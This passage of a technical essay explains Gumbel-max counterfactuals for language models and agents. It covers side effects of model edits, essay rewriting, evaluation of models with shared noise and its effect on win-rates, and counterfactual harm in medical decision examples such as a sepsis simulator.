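The edited model then generates a new version of the text. At each position, it adds the inferred noise to its logits and selects the token with the largest sum. If the new text is longer than the original, the extra positions use newly sampled noise.

Suppose again that three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, and that the text contains the second. The winning sum comes from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log(e² + e + 1), or about 2.41. An edit then lowers the second token's logit from 1 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Here are two possible draws.

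| | Draw A | Draw B |
|---|---|---|
| Winning sum (second token) | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Sums of the first and third tokens | 1.8 and 0.3 | 2.1 and −0.4 |
| Noise for the three tokens | −0.2, 2.4, 0.3 | 0.1, 1.6, −0.4 |
| Sums in the edited model | 1.8, 2.4, 0.3 | 2.1, 1.6, −0.4 |
| Token from the edited model | Second | First |

Draws A and B both fit the observed text, but they give different counterfactuals. The second token won by 1.6 in draw A and by 0.5 in draw B. The edit reduces that lead by 1, so the token still wins in A but loses in B. The text shows which token won but not by how much, so many noise values fit it and the counterfactual is a distribution over outcomes. In this example, the second token still wins after the edit in about 44% of the draws that fit the text, compared with 11% of fresh runs of the edited model.

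So a single counterfactual sentence produced this way is only one that the edited model might have written. To draw a firm conclusion about one sentence, we'd need to infer its noise many times. Averages over many sentences are safer, because inferring the noise gives the same average as saving it would have, provided the original model actually wrote the sentences.

### Side effects in GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b

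Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to test whether edits change only what they are meant to change. They tried three kinds of edit on two models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. The first, knowledge editing with MEMIT, makes a small change to the weights to rewrite one fact. They edited one copy of GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and another to place koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They couldn't get MEMIT to work on LLaMA3-8b. The second, steering, changes activations while the model runs. They used one form meant to make LLaMA3-8b more truthful, and applied another to both models that makes the activations for men's biographies resemble those for women's. The third was instruction tuning, for which they compared LLaMA3-8b with its released instruction-following version.

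For each edit, the original model generated up to 25 tokens from each of 500 prompts, which were the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences. These texts have almost nothing to do with the Louvre, koalas or the other targets, so a perfectly precise edit would leave nearly all of them unchanged. The two MEMIT edits changed the texts least, with an edit distance between original and counterfactual of 10–15% of the text's length, while steering and instruction tuning changed them more.

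The average seems to combine identical pairs with pairs that differ. In the paper's small random sample of outputs, eight of the ten MEMIT pairs are identical, and the other two diverge partway through. In one of those two, the koala edit changes a species' location from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and northern Italy. None of the 20 pairs from steering and instruction tuning are identical.

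If eight in ten texts stay unchanged through 25 tokens, the chance of a change is about 0.9% per token, and only about 41% of texts would stay unchanged through 100 tokens. Ten pairs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows that the 10–15% figure is specific to short texts. The same edits would probably look less precise on whole pages.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the Louvre edit on sentences about the Louvre itself. They collected 75 sentences in which the original GPT2-XL mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, and generated a counterfactual for each. Of the counterfactuals, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris.

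The 54.6% figure is not the edit's success rate. The researchers selected sentences that mentioned Paris, so the inferred noise tends to favour Paris, and fresh runs of the edited model should mention Rome more often. The difference is small where the original model was almost certain to write "Paris" and larger where it could easily have written something else. Three of the 13 prompts also already contain the word, as in "Paris is home to museums such as", and no edit to the model can remove it from the prompt.

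The edit can also change more than the city. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and in the counterfactual Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this could be a side effect of the edit or the result of associations the model already had. A pope is a reasonable thing to mention after "Rome". To separate the two explanations, one could put "Rome" into the sentence by hand and let the unedited model continue with the same noise. If the pope still appeared, he would not be a side effect of the edit to the weights.

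### How much depends on the Gumbel noise

The edit distances come from pairs of texts, so they depend on how the sampler pairs the outputs of the two models. Let D be the total probability that editing the model moves from some tokens to others at a given step (the total variation distance). With any sampler, the token changes in at least a share D of runs, so part of the effect doesn't depend on the pairing. If each model were sampled with fresh noise, the token would change far more often. Even with no edit, two samples drawn this way differ half the time when the model gives each of two tokens a probability of one half.

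Sharing Gumbel noise keeps the chance of a changed token fairly close to the minimum, D. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, prove that two models sharing this noise pick the same token with probability at least (1 − D)/(1 + D). The chance of a change is therefore at most 2D/(1 + D), which is less than twice the minimum. When there are only two possible tokens, the chance of a change equals the minimum.

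A factor of two per token can matter over a whole text. If D is 0.02 at every step, each token has a 2% to 3.9% chance of changing. Of 100-token texts, 13% would stay unchanged with the best possible pairing, but only about 2% would in the worst case for Gumbel noise.

Real language models seem to be far from the worst case. Daliri and colleagues compared a large and a small version of Google's Gemma model on 32-token answers, drawing shared noise 20,000 times for each token. The two versions' rate of agreement was often close to the maximum that any method would allow. This suggests that, up to the first changed token, Gumbel noise adds little to the side effects that Ravfogel and colleagues measured. After that token, the two models continue from different texts, and if one text is a word longer, the noise also becomes misaligned, so the distance between the texts may grow for reasons that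 have little to do with the edit.

*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) proves that no sampler could reach the minimum for every possible edit. Daliri and colleagues give a short argument for why. Imagine three versions of a model, each of which splits its probability equally between two of three tokens and leaves out a different one. A sampler designed for just two of the versions could make them agree half the time. But no token is available to all three versions, so for any noise, at most one of the three pairs can agree. Averaged over the pairs, they agree at most a third of the time.

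A sampler can still do better than Gumbel-max on a chosen set of comparisons, and Lorberbom and colleagues train samplers to do so, mainly to get less variable estimates of a treatment's effect. A researcher who wanted an edit to look precise could in principle train a sampler to keep the original and edited models' texts as similar as possible without changing either model's probabilities.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice with a model of human decisions that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In Thurstone's model, each option has a fixed score, independent noise is added to each score, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If there are more than two tokens and the scores are the language model's logits, only Gumbel noise reproduces the language model's probabilities. This uniqueness result depends on assuming that tokens are chosen in Thurstone's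 way, an assumption that Ravfogel and colleagues describe as an appeal to precedent.

The ranking of the edits is more trustworthy than the distances, because all the edits went through the same procedure. Reporting D as well would help, since anyone with both models can compute it at each step of a text without choosing a sampler. So would including a harmless change to the weights about as large as the edits, like the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues recommend for prompts. Without one, it's hard to tell how much of the 10–15% is specific to MEMIT and how much would follow from almost any small change.

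### Recovered noise as a writing tool

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the recovered noise is real. The Gumbel Machine, an essay-rewriting system by McNichols and colleagues, uses the noise only to keep a rewrite close to the student's essay. Replaying the noise more strongly makes the intended grade harder to reach, and at extreme settings the text is no longer fluent.

The system infers the noise with a shortcut. It gives the student's token enough noise to lift it above the highest logit, then draws the noise for the other tokens so that their sums stay below. This avoids adding up exp(ℓ(t)) over the vocabulary. The resulting noise always reproduces the essay, but it isn't drawn with exactly the right probabilities. In the three-token example, the shortcut always gives a winning sum above 2, while the exact method gives one below 2 about 22% of the time. This would be a flaw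 in a measurement of side effects, but it's much less of a problem in a writing tool, which scales the noise down anyway.

Replay alone didn't help the rewrites reach the intended grade, so McNichols and colleagues trained the model in two stages, first on student writing and then on pairs of texts in which only one text had the requested grade. The table gives results for summaries by school students. Agreement measures how well the intended grade matches an automated marker's grade, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

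| Training | Noise replayed? | Similarity to the original | Agreement with the intended grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | No | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| First stage | Yes | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| Both stages | No | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Both stages | Yes | 0.39 | 0.67 |

After only the first stage, replay nearly copies the essay, whatever the grade. After both stages, it makes the rewrites somewhat more similar to the essays with almost no loss of agreement. On a second set of essays, by university students learning English, replay reduced agreement more, from 0.61 to 0.40, while raising similarity from 0.22 to 0.48.

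Four teachers compared the Gumbel Machine's rewrites with those of a model that had been told to make minimal edits. When they saw a difference in similarity, they found the Gumbel Machine's version closer to the student's text 62% of the time. They didn't find it significantly more useful overall, though they tended to prefer it when they also judged it more similar.

McNichols and colleagues state that their rewrites are counterfactuals of a stand-in model, not the student. Students don't write by adding Gumbel noise to a language model's logits. They also plan, revise and go back to earlier sentences, which a model writing one token after another doesn't represent. The noise alone isn't enough to preserve the student's style. With full-strength replay in the untrained model, similarity averaged 0.61 when the prompt included the student's text and 0.33 when it didn't.

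## Comparing models that share the same random numbers

Replaying a text's noise through an edited model showed what the edit had changed, and the same method can help decide which of two models is better. An evaluator normally gives both models the same questions but lets each sample its answers with its own noise, so part of the difference in their scores is luck. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving both models the same noise as well. This makes comparisons of average scores more precise. It also changes how often one model beats another, which is much less clearly an improvement.

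### The model as the variable

Their causal model adds one variable to the equations for sampling a text: M, the language model that generates the answer. The equation for the token probabilities becomes Dᵢ = f(Sᵢ₋₁, M), and the other equations stay the same. The intervention do(M = m) replaces the language model but keeps the prompt and the noise fixed. Running two language models with the same prompt and noise therefore gives one model's answer and what the other would have answered in the same run.

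An ordinary evaluation makes the same two interventions but draws new noise for each. Whether the noise is shared or not, each model gives every answer with its usual probability, and only the pairing of the two models' answers differs. Sharing noise therefore can't change either model's average score, but it can change any quantity that depends on that pairing.

### The variance identity

Let A and B be the scores of two models on one question, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected difference is E(A) − E(B), however the answers pair up. The variance of the difference is

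Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

With independent noise, the covariance on a given question is 0. Shared noise therefore lowers the variance by twice the covariance if the covariance is positive.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and two models are right with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. If each model's score is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the difference between their scores has variance 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 with independent noise. With shared noise and the Gumbel-max sampler, the second model is right whenever the first one is. In 10% of runs the difference is 1, and in the rest it is 0, so the variance is 0.09. The number of samples needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so shared noise reduces the number of samples needed on this question by 82%.

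The identity uses the covariance within each question, averaged over the questions. Scores also covary across a benchmark because some questions are hard for every model, but an evaluator already benefits from this by giving both models the same questions. Estimating the covariance from pooled results would wrongly attribute this benefit to the shared random numbers.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two parts of the variance. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from sampling different answers to the same question. Sharing random numbers reduces only prediction noise, which Wang finds is usually the larger part when two models answer the same questions.

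Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the covariance is positive in two cases. In the first, there are only two possible one-token answers and the sampler is counterfactually stable, as Gumbel-max is. If the models' success rates are p and p′, where p is the smaller, both models are right in a fraction p of runs, so the covariance is p − pp′ = p(1 − p′). This is positive unless the weaker model is never right or the stronger one always is. In the second case, more than two answers are possible, but the sampler must be Gumbel-max and the two models' probabilities must be close enough.

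For one-token answers, Gumbel noise should also give a positive covariance, because more noise on a right token, or less on a wrong one, can only help each model to be right. Noise that favours one model therefore tends to favour the other. Long answers are less predictable, because after the first difference the same noise acts on different choices. Simulation researchers, who call the method common random numbers, have the same problem. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes an epidemic model in which one extra infection can use up random numbers that other events would have received, so the two simulations no longer use the same numbers for the same events.

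### How many samples it saves

For one pair of models, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same precision on the computer science questions of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Across several benchmarks and model families, they needed up to 75% fewer samples, and the savings were largest for similar models.

*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain for long answers that an AI judge grades from 1 to 10. It compares a small Qwen model with three later versions from the same training run. With 16 answers per prompt, shared token noise reduced the standard error to between 0.83 and 0.88 of its value under independent noise. Squaring those ratios shows that shared noise needs about 23–32% fewer samples for the same precision.

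Another way of sharing noise did better. It works on whole answers instead of single tokens:

1. Draw an answer from the original model.
2. Let the updated model keep it with probability p′/p, or always if p′ is larger than p, where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities for that entire answer.
3. If the updated model doesn't keep it, draw an answer from among those that it favours more than the original model does.

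This makes the two answers identical as often as possible, and it reduced the standard error to between 0.72 and 0.77. The judge also needn't grade identical answers, because their scores cancel in the difference. The total cost of generating and grading the same number of answers fell by 9–15%, compared with 1–3% for shared token noise. These savings are much smaller than the savings in samples, but the evaluator also gets a more precise result.

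With more than two models, one set of noise can't make every pair agree as often as possible, as the earlier example of three models and three tokens showed. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026) instead links the models in a tree, where neighbours agree as often as their probabilities allow. Models that choose the same answer to the same question share a single piece of feedback. The method reached about the same precision as separate tests while using roughly 40% as much feedback for six models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and roughly 80% as much for twelve models on RewardBench. In both cases, each model always gave the same answer to a given question, so the saving came from sharing questions and feedback, not from token noise.

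Even when models share the same noise, comparing many of them at once can produce false positives. Six models make 15 pairs, and the models in at least one pair can easily look significantly different by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, finds that claims about which of six models is better are justified only after accounting for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

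### Why win-rates behave differently

Many evaluations compare answers from different models instead of scoring each answer separately. Users of the website Chatbot Arena, for example, see answers from two models side by side and vote for the better one or declare a draw. A model's win-rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins, so it depends on which answers are paired.

Suppose two models answer a prompt that has one right and one wrong answer, with success rates p and p′, where p′ is larger. A model wins if it is right and the other is wrong. With independent noise, the better model wins with probability p′(1 − p) and the worse one with probability p(1 − p′). With shared noise and a stable sampler, the better model is right whenever the worse one is, so the worse one never wins and the better one wins with probability p′ − p.

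For success rates of p = 0.40 and p′ = 0.48, the better model wins 28.8% of comparisons with independent noise and 8% with shared noise. The worse model wins 20.8% and 0%, respectively. In both cases, the better model's wins exceed its losses by 8 percentage points, because p′(1 − p) − p(1 − p′) = p′ − p. Independent noise adds the same number of wins to each model, so it doesn't change which one ranks higher.

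That reasoning breaks down for three or more models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common prompts. The models' success rates are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.50 on the first prompt, and 1, 0.90 and 0.89 on the second. The table shows how often each model beats each of the others.

| | First prompt, independent noise | Second prompt, independent noise | First prompt, shared noise | Second prompt, shared noise |
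|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 beats model 2 | 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 | 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model 1 beats model 3 | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 | 1 × 0.11 = 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Model 2 beats model 1 | 0.48 × 0.60 = 0.288 | 0.90 × 0 = 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Model 2 beats model 3 | 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.24 | 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.099 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 beats model 1 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.89 × 0 = 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
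| Model 3 beats model 2 | 0.50 × 0.52 = 0.26 | 0.89 × 0.10 = 0.089 | 0.02 | 0 |

A model's overall win-rate is the average over both prompts and both opponents. For model 1 with independent noise, this is (0.208 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.11)/4 = 0.1545.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-rate with independent noise | 0.1545 | 0.15675 | 0.16225 |
| Win-rate with shared noise | 0.0525 | 0.0225 | 0.03 |
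| Average success rate | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.695 |
| Win-rate with half a point per tie, either kind of noise | 0.50375 | 0.49625 | 0.50 |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last with independent noise, while model 1 ranks first with shared noise. Both rankings are based on exact probabilities, so collecting more votes wouldn't make them agree.

The difference comes from the ties. On the first prompt, every model is right about half the time, so independent noise produces many lucky wins. On the second prompt, model 1 is always right, so independent noise adds nothing to its wins. It does add to the wins of models 2 and 3 against each other. Overall, independent noise raises model 1's win-rate by about 0.10 and the other two by about 0.13 each, which is enough to move model 1 from first place to last. Each model also has as many lucky losses as lucky wins, but a win-rate doesn't distinguish a loss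 from a tie. Giving half a point for each tie fixes this, because the total then depends only on wins minus losses, which is the same with either kind of noise. The last row of the table has the models in order of their average success.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also compared models on 500 real chat prompts from Chatbot Arena, using a strong language model to judge the answers. The win-rates differed between independent and shared noise, and so did the relative ranking of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit version, a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely. Two models this similar often write the same answer when they share noise, which turns many of their wins and losses against each other into ties.

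### Whether randomness confounds ordinary rankings

The 2025 version of the paper concludes that a model's apparent advantage in existing evaluations may be "confounded" by the randomness of generation. Corvelo Benz and colleagues dropped this sentence from the abstract of the 2026 conference version, and I think they were right to. Confounding normally means that something influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Here the treatment is the model, which the evaluator chooses, and the noise doesn't influence that choice. With enough votes, the ordinary win-rate converges on the probability that a fresh answer from one model beats a fresh answer from the other. This is a valid interventional quantity, and it describes what users encounter.

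The example shows a real fault, since independent noise ranks the most accurate model last. The cause is that ties earn no credit, and shared noise doesn't reliably fix this. Suppose model A is always right on one prompt and always wrong on another, while B is right 55% of the time on both and C is right 50% of the time on both, so B is the most accurate. With independent noise, the win-rates are 0.2375 for A and 0.275 for B, which correctly ranks B above A. With shared noise, they are 0.2375 for A and 0.1625 for B, which wrongly ranks A above B.

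The shared-noise win-rate also depends on the sampler. If two models have success rates of 0.40 and 0.48, the better model's win-rate is 8% under a stable sampler, but it would be 48% under a sampler that made the models never succeed in the same run. Because the win-rate can vary this much while each model's probabilities stay the same, it is hard to regard it as the better model's true advantage.

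Medical researchers have a similar dispute about trials that compare patients in pairs. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) distinguishes two probabilities. One is the probability that a patient would do better with treatment than without it. The other is the probability that a random treated patient does better than a random untreated one. Trial data can't identify the first, and the two can lead to opposite recommendations.

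For example, suppose three patients would live 1, 2 and 3 years without treatment, and 2, 3 and 0 years with it. Treatment helps two of the three. But if we compare each treated outcome with each untreated one, treatment wins three of the nine comparisons, loses four and ties two. *Who's Winning?* (2026) discusses this kind of disagreement as Hand's paradox. Giving each tie half a point doesn't remove the disagreement, so that remedy works for right and wrong answers but not in general for answers with several grades of quality. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) points out that the difference between average outcomes is the same at the individual and population levels, so it avoids this problem.

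Even and Josse regard the first probability as the ideal, which makes sense for patients, whose bodies stay the same whichever treatment they get. But a language model draws new noise for each request, so the noise isn't a lasting trait of the user or the prompt. As a practical compromise, Even and Josse propose comparing different patients with the same recorded characteristics. The equivalent for language models is to compare independent answers to the same prompt, as Chatbot Arena already does.

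### Which number to use

A buyer choosing a model for future customers needs to know how good its answers will be on average, or how often people will prefer a fresh answer from it to a fresh answer from a competitor. Independent noise gives this preference rate directly. Either kind of noise works for comparing average quality, and shared noise makes the comparison more precise if the buyer can run both models.

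Shared noise is most useful to developers who have compressed or retrained a model. They usually want to know whether average quality fell, often by a very small amount, and the two versions are similar enough that sharing noise greatly reduces the number of samples needed. The pairs of answers that differ can also suggest what went wrong, though which pairs appear depends on the sampler.

Regulators are more likely to care about how often a model gives a dangerous answer. This rate is a property of one model, so pairing adds nothing. If a rule required a comparison, the difference between two models' rates would be better than a shared-noise win-rate, because a company could change the win-rate by choosing a different sampler.

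Anyone who uses win-rates should say how they count ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 30–40% of votes in three arena datasets were draws. Rating systems such as Elo count a draw as half a win, so the reversal in the three-model example doesn't directly apply to them. However, Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 1–3%, because draws often reflect an easy question rather than two equal models.

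With shared noise, ignoring draws would make a small advantage look overwhelming. In the case of 0.40 against 0.48, the better model wins 58% of the decisive votes with independent noise but 100% with shared noise. Even with independent noise, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties are most common between closely matched models and that discarding them makes differences look easier to detect than they are.

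Human preferences can cause a further problem because they may not follow a single score. Zhang and colleagues imagine three answers where people prefer the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. If two identical models each give all three answers equally often, their answers can be paired so that either model wins every time. So for preferences of this kind, even wins minus losses can depend on the pairing. Identical models that share Gumbel noise would still tie, though, because they would always give the same answer.

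### Where shared noise is unavailable or unhelpful

To share token noise, two models must have the same vocabulary. Models from different families usually split text into different tokens, so there is no natural way to match their random numbers. The evaluator also needs the models' token probabilities and control of the sampler. This is easy with downloaded models, but companies that offer models only over the internet rarely allow it. Evaluators therefore can't use shared random numbers for many of the comparisons buyers care about most, those between the best models of competing companies.

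Even when models can share random numbers, sharing helps little if they seldom give the same answer. Wen's tree has the same limitation, and needs nearly as much feedback as separate tests when the models almost never agree.

Averaging several answers per question works for any model. If two models have the same prediction variance v on a question and their scores have correlation r, then with K answers from each, the prediction part of the variance of their score difference is 2v(1 − r)/K. A correlation of 0.5 from shared noise therefore reduces this variance as much as doubling the number of answers, while a correlation of 0.1 reduces the number of answers needed by only a tenth. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the standard error for a typical pair of models is 6% with separate questions, 4% with the same questions, and 1–2% with the same questions and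 averaging. Wang calls fixing the random seed brittle because it works only on the exact same model. But shared noise also reduces the number of answers needed to compare similar models, which suggests that Wang's judgment is too harsh when the evaluator controls the noise token by token. For models from different companies, averaging is usually the only option.

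## Agents acting in random environments

In the cases so far, the randomness came from a language model sampling tokens, which anyone running the model can record. An agent also acts in an environment that has its own randomness. For example, a program that recommends drug doses may pick at random between two good options, and its developer can log the pick. But whether the patient recovers also depends on random factors in the patient's body, which nobody records. Answering counterfactual questions about agents therefore requires an assumption about this unrecorded noise.

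### Agent noise and environment noise

The standard model of an agent in a random environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and reinforcement learning methods learn a policy that earns a high total reward.

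To write this process as a structural causal model, we give the agent and the environment separate noise variables, V and U. At each step t:

- Aₜ = π(Sₜ, Vₜ). The policy π picks an action, using the agent's noise.
- Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ). The environment moves to a new state, using its own noise.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this separation with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with separate node types for the agent's decision, its utility (what it tries to maximize) and everything else. Every variable has a mechanism except the decision, which gets one only when someone supplies a policy. The decision still has its own noise variable, so the policy can be random. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes this variable as a private random seed. When there are several agents, each can have its own noise variable. For example, *Actual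 Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses separate Gumbel noise for the states, the observations and each agent's actions.

One of Everitt and colleagues' examples is a system that picks posts to earn clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and also indirectly by changing the user's opinions. To separate the two effects, we can ask how often a user would click on the usual posts if she had the opinions that some other posts would have given her. The answer combines two situations that never occur together, so it depends on keeping the user's noise the same in both.

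Suppose an agent took action a and failed, and we ask whether action b would have worked. Setting Aₜ to b overrides the agent's noise Vₜ at that step, so the answer depends on the environment's noise Uₜ. The agent's noise matters again at later steps if the agent keeps choosing its own actions, starting from a state it never reached in the real run. The designer can record Vₜ, for example by saving the state of the random number generator. But Uₜ includes everything else that affects the next state, such as an immune response or the behaviour of other drivers. We see only what happened after action a, and have to assume how the same Uₜ would have affected the outcome of b.

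Tian and Pearl point out that using such an answer to guide a future decision also requires assuming that the noise represents circumstances that are unknown but fixed, like a lasting trait of the patient. If the circumstances change, what would have happened last week is a poor guide to what will happen now.

### Equal recovery rates, different harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show why the environment's noise can matter ethically. In their example, half of all patients die of a disease without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Half of the 40% whom treatment 1 doesn't help survive anyway, so 80% of patients recover with either treatment.

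The table sorts patients by what would happen to them with and without treatment. It assumes that a treatment's effect on a patient is independent of whether the patient would have survived without treatment.

| | Lives either way | Lives only if treated | Lives only if untreated | Dies either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

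For every ten patients treated, treatment 2 kills one who would have lived without it, while treatment 1 kills nobody. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment 1 for this reason. An agent that maximizes the recovery rate would be indifferent between the two.

They define the harm of an action as the expected amount by which the outcome falls short of what a default action, here no treatment, would have produced for the same person. Cases where the action did better count as zero. Benefit is the expected amount by which the outcome exceeds the default outcome, with cases where the action did worse counted as zero. They prove that benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so the difference is 0.3 for both.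 A harm-averse agent gives extra weight to harm.

Another of their examples is an AI assistant that manages an investment for a user called Alice. It can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes this trade, and may shrink or cancel her investment to reduce the risk. An assistant that penalizes harm never lowers her expected return, because it distinguishes losses that it causes from those the market would have caused anyway. The meaning of "the same noise" is clear here because one small investor hardly affects the market.

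This is much harder to say for a patient. In a trial of either treatment, 50% of patients would survive without it and 80% with it. The share who live only if untreated could then be anything from 0% to 20%. The treatments do differ, but we know this only from the description of how they work, which the trial doesn't show. A doctor might learn how they work by finding out whether patients died of the disease or of the drug.

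Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that avoiding counterfactual harm can also send a decision-maker in circles. They imagine three options for tuberculosis, whose outcomes rank from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

| Option | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 or 5, each with probability 1/2 |
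| Weak antibiotics | 3 with probability 5/6, 6 with probability 1/6 |

No matter how the noise connects the outcomes, strong antibiotics are better than going untreated for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. But going untreated is better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. Someone who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many people as it harms would end up with weak antibiotics, which leave most patients worse off than going untreated. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, and calculating it requires no assumption about the noise.

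The circle depends on counting patients and on changing the baseline after every switch. Richens and colleagues' penalty instead weighs how much each patient loses. With a fixed default, it also gives every option a single score, so the options can't be ranked in a circle. The objection therefore doesn't refute their definition, but the definition still requires a causal model that data alone can't provide.

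### Counterfactual patients in a sepsis simulator

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a treatment policy learned by a computer would do better than its doctors. Testing the policy on patients could be dangerous. Statistical methods can estimate the policy's average result from past records, but the average doesn't show which patients it would have saved or killed. A doctor could read the records alongside the policy's suggestions, but would have to guess how each patient would have responded.

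Oberst and Sontag introduced the Gumbel-max causal model to identify the cases most worth reading. They prove that the average gain from a new policy equals the average difference between counterfactual and observed rewards across past patients. Every causal model that reproduces the transition probabilities gives the same average, but the models assign different gains to individual patients. Monotonicity determines these individual gains only for yes/no outcomes. Because patients have many possible states, Oberst and Sontag chose the Gumbel-max model for its stability.

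To generate a counterfactual history for a patient, they proceed as follows:

1. For each step of the real history, draw Gumbel noise that fits the observed move from one state to the next.
2. Start from the patient's real first state.
3. Apply the action that the new policy would choose.
4. Combine the transition probabilities for that state and action with the noise for that step to get the next state, and repeat from step 3.

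The counterfactual history matches the real one until the new policy chooses a different action. After that, the noise from each real step applies to a different action and often to a different state. Drawing the noise several times gives several histories for each patient.

Oberst and Sontag tested this on a simple simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and the treatments are antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and leaves hospital once all four are normal and treatment has stopped. One in five patients has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

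The researchers deliberately set up a failure. The simulated doctors followed a nearly optimal policy, except that they took a random alternative action 5% of the time. The researchers deleted glucose and diabetes from 1,000 of the doctors' patient histories, estimated the transition probabilities from the remaining data, and used those probabilities to learn a new policy. The new policy was worse than the doctors', but two standard methods of estimating its average result made it look better. The average over counterfactual histories, which relied on the same faulty transition probabilities, also made it look better.

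The individual histories were more useful. About 10% of the patients died in reality but were discharged in most of their counterfactual histories. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned model did not include glucose. In its data, patients had usually gone home when their other three signs were normal and treatment stopped, so the model predicted a quick discharge. A doctor with the full chart would notice the mistake at once.

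The choice of noise matters fairly little in this use. Another causal model might have flagged somewhat different patients, but the low glucose was in the chart regardless of which model was used. The choice matters more when a court wants to know whether a particular patient would have lived, because the answer depends on the causal model.

### Stable models that disagree

Oberst and Sontag left open whether Gumbel-max is the only model that satisfies stability for every set of probabilities. Haugh and Singal (2022) show in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* that it is not, and that stability can allow the kind of outcome it was meant to exclude.

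In their example, a patient's outcome is bad, better or best. The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. An untreated patient had the outcome "better". Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. Stability still permits "bad" as the counterfactual outcome, because treatment multiplies the probability of "better" by two-thirds and leaves that of "bad" unchanged.

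For these probabilities, stability fixes the chance that the outcome would have stayed the same at 2/3, but does not determine how the remaining third divides between "bad" and "best". All three models below satisfy stability.

| Model | Bad | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with outcomes in order of quality | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Gumbel-max | 6% | 67% | 27% |
| Least favourable stable model | 33% | 67% | 0% |

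Only the threshold model is consistent with what the doctors know. It is inverse-transform sampling, which worked badly for language models because the order of their tokens is arbitrary. Medical outcomes have a natural order, so here the method makes good use of that knowledge.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise using Thurstone's model of human choice. That defence doesn't apply to a disease, because nobody chooses a patient's next state.

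Haugh and Singal instead calculate the lowest and highest answers that any compatible causal model could give. They apply this to a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for her mammograms, and ask how likely she would have been to survive with regular screening. Their model has seven states, some hidden because a tumour can grow undetected, and each step lasts six months.

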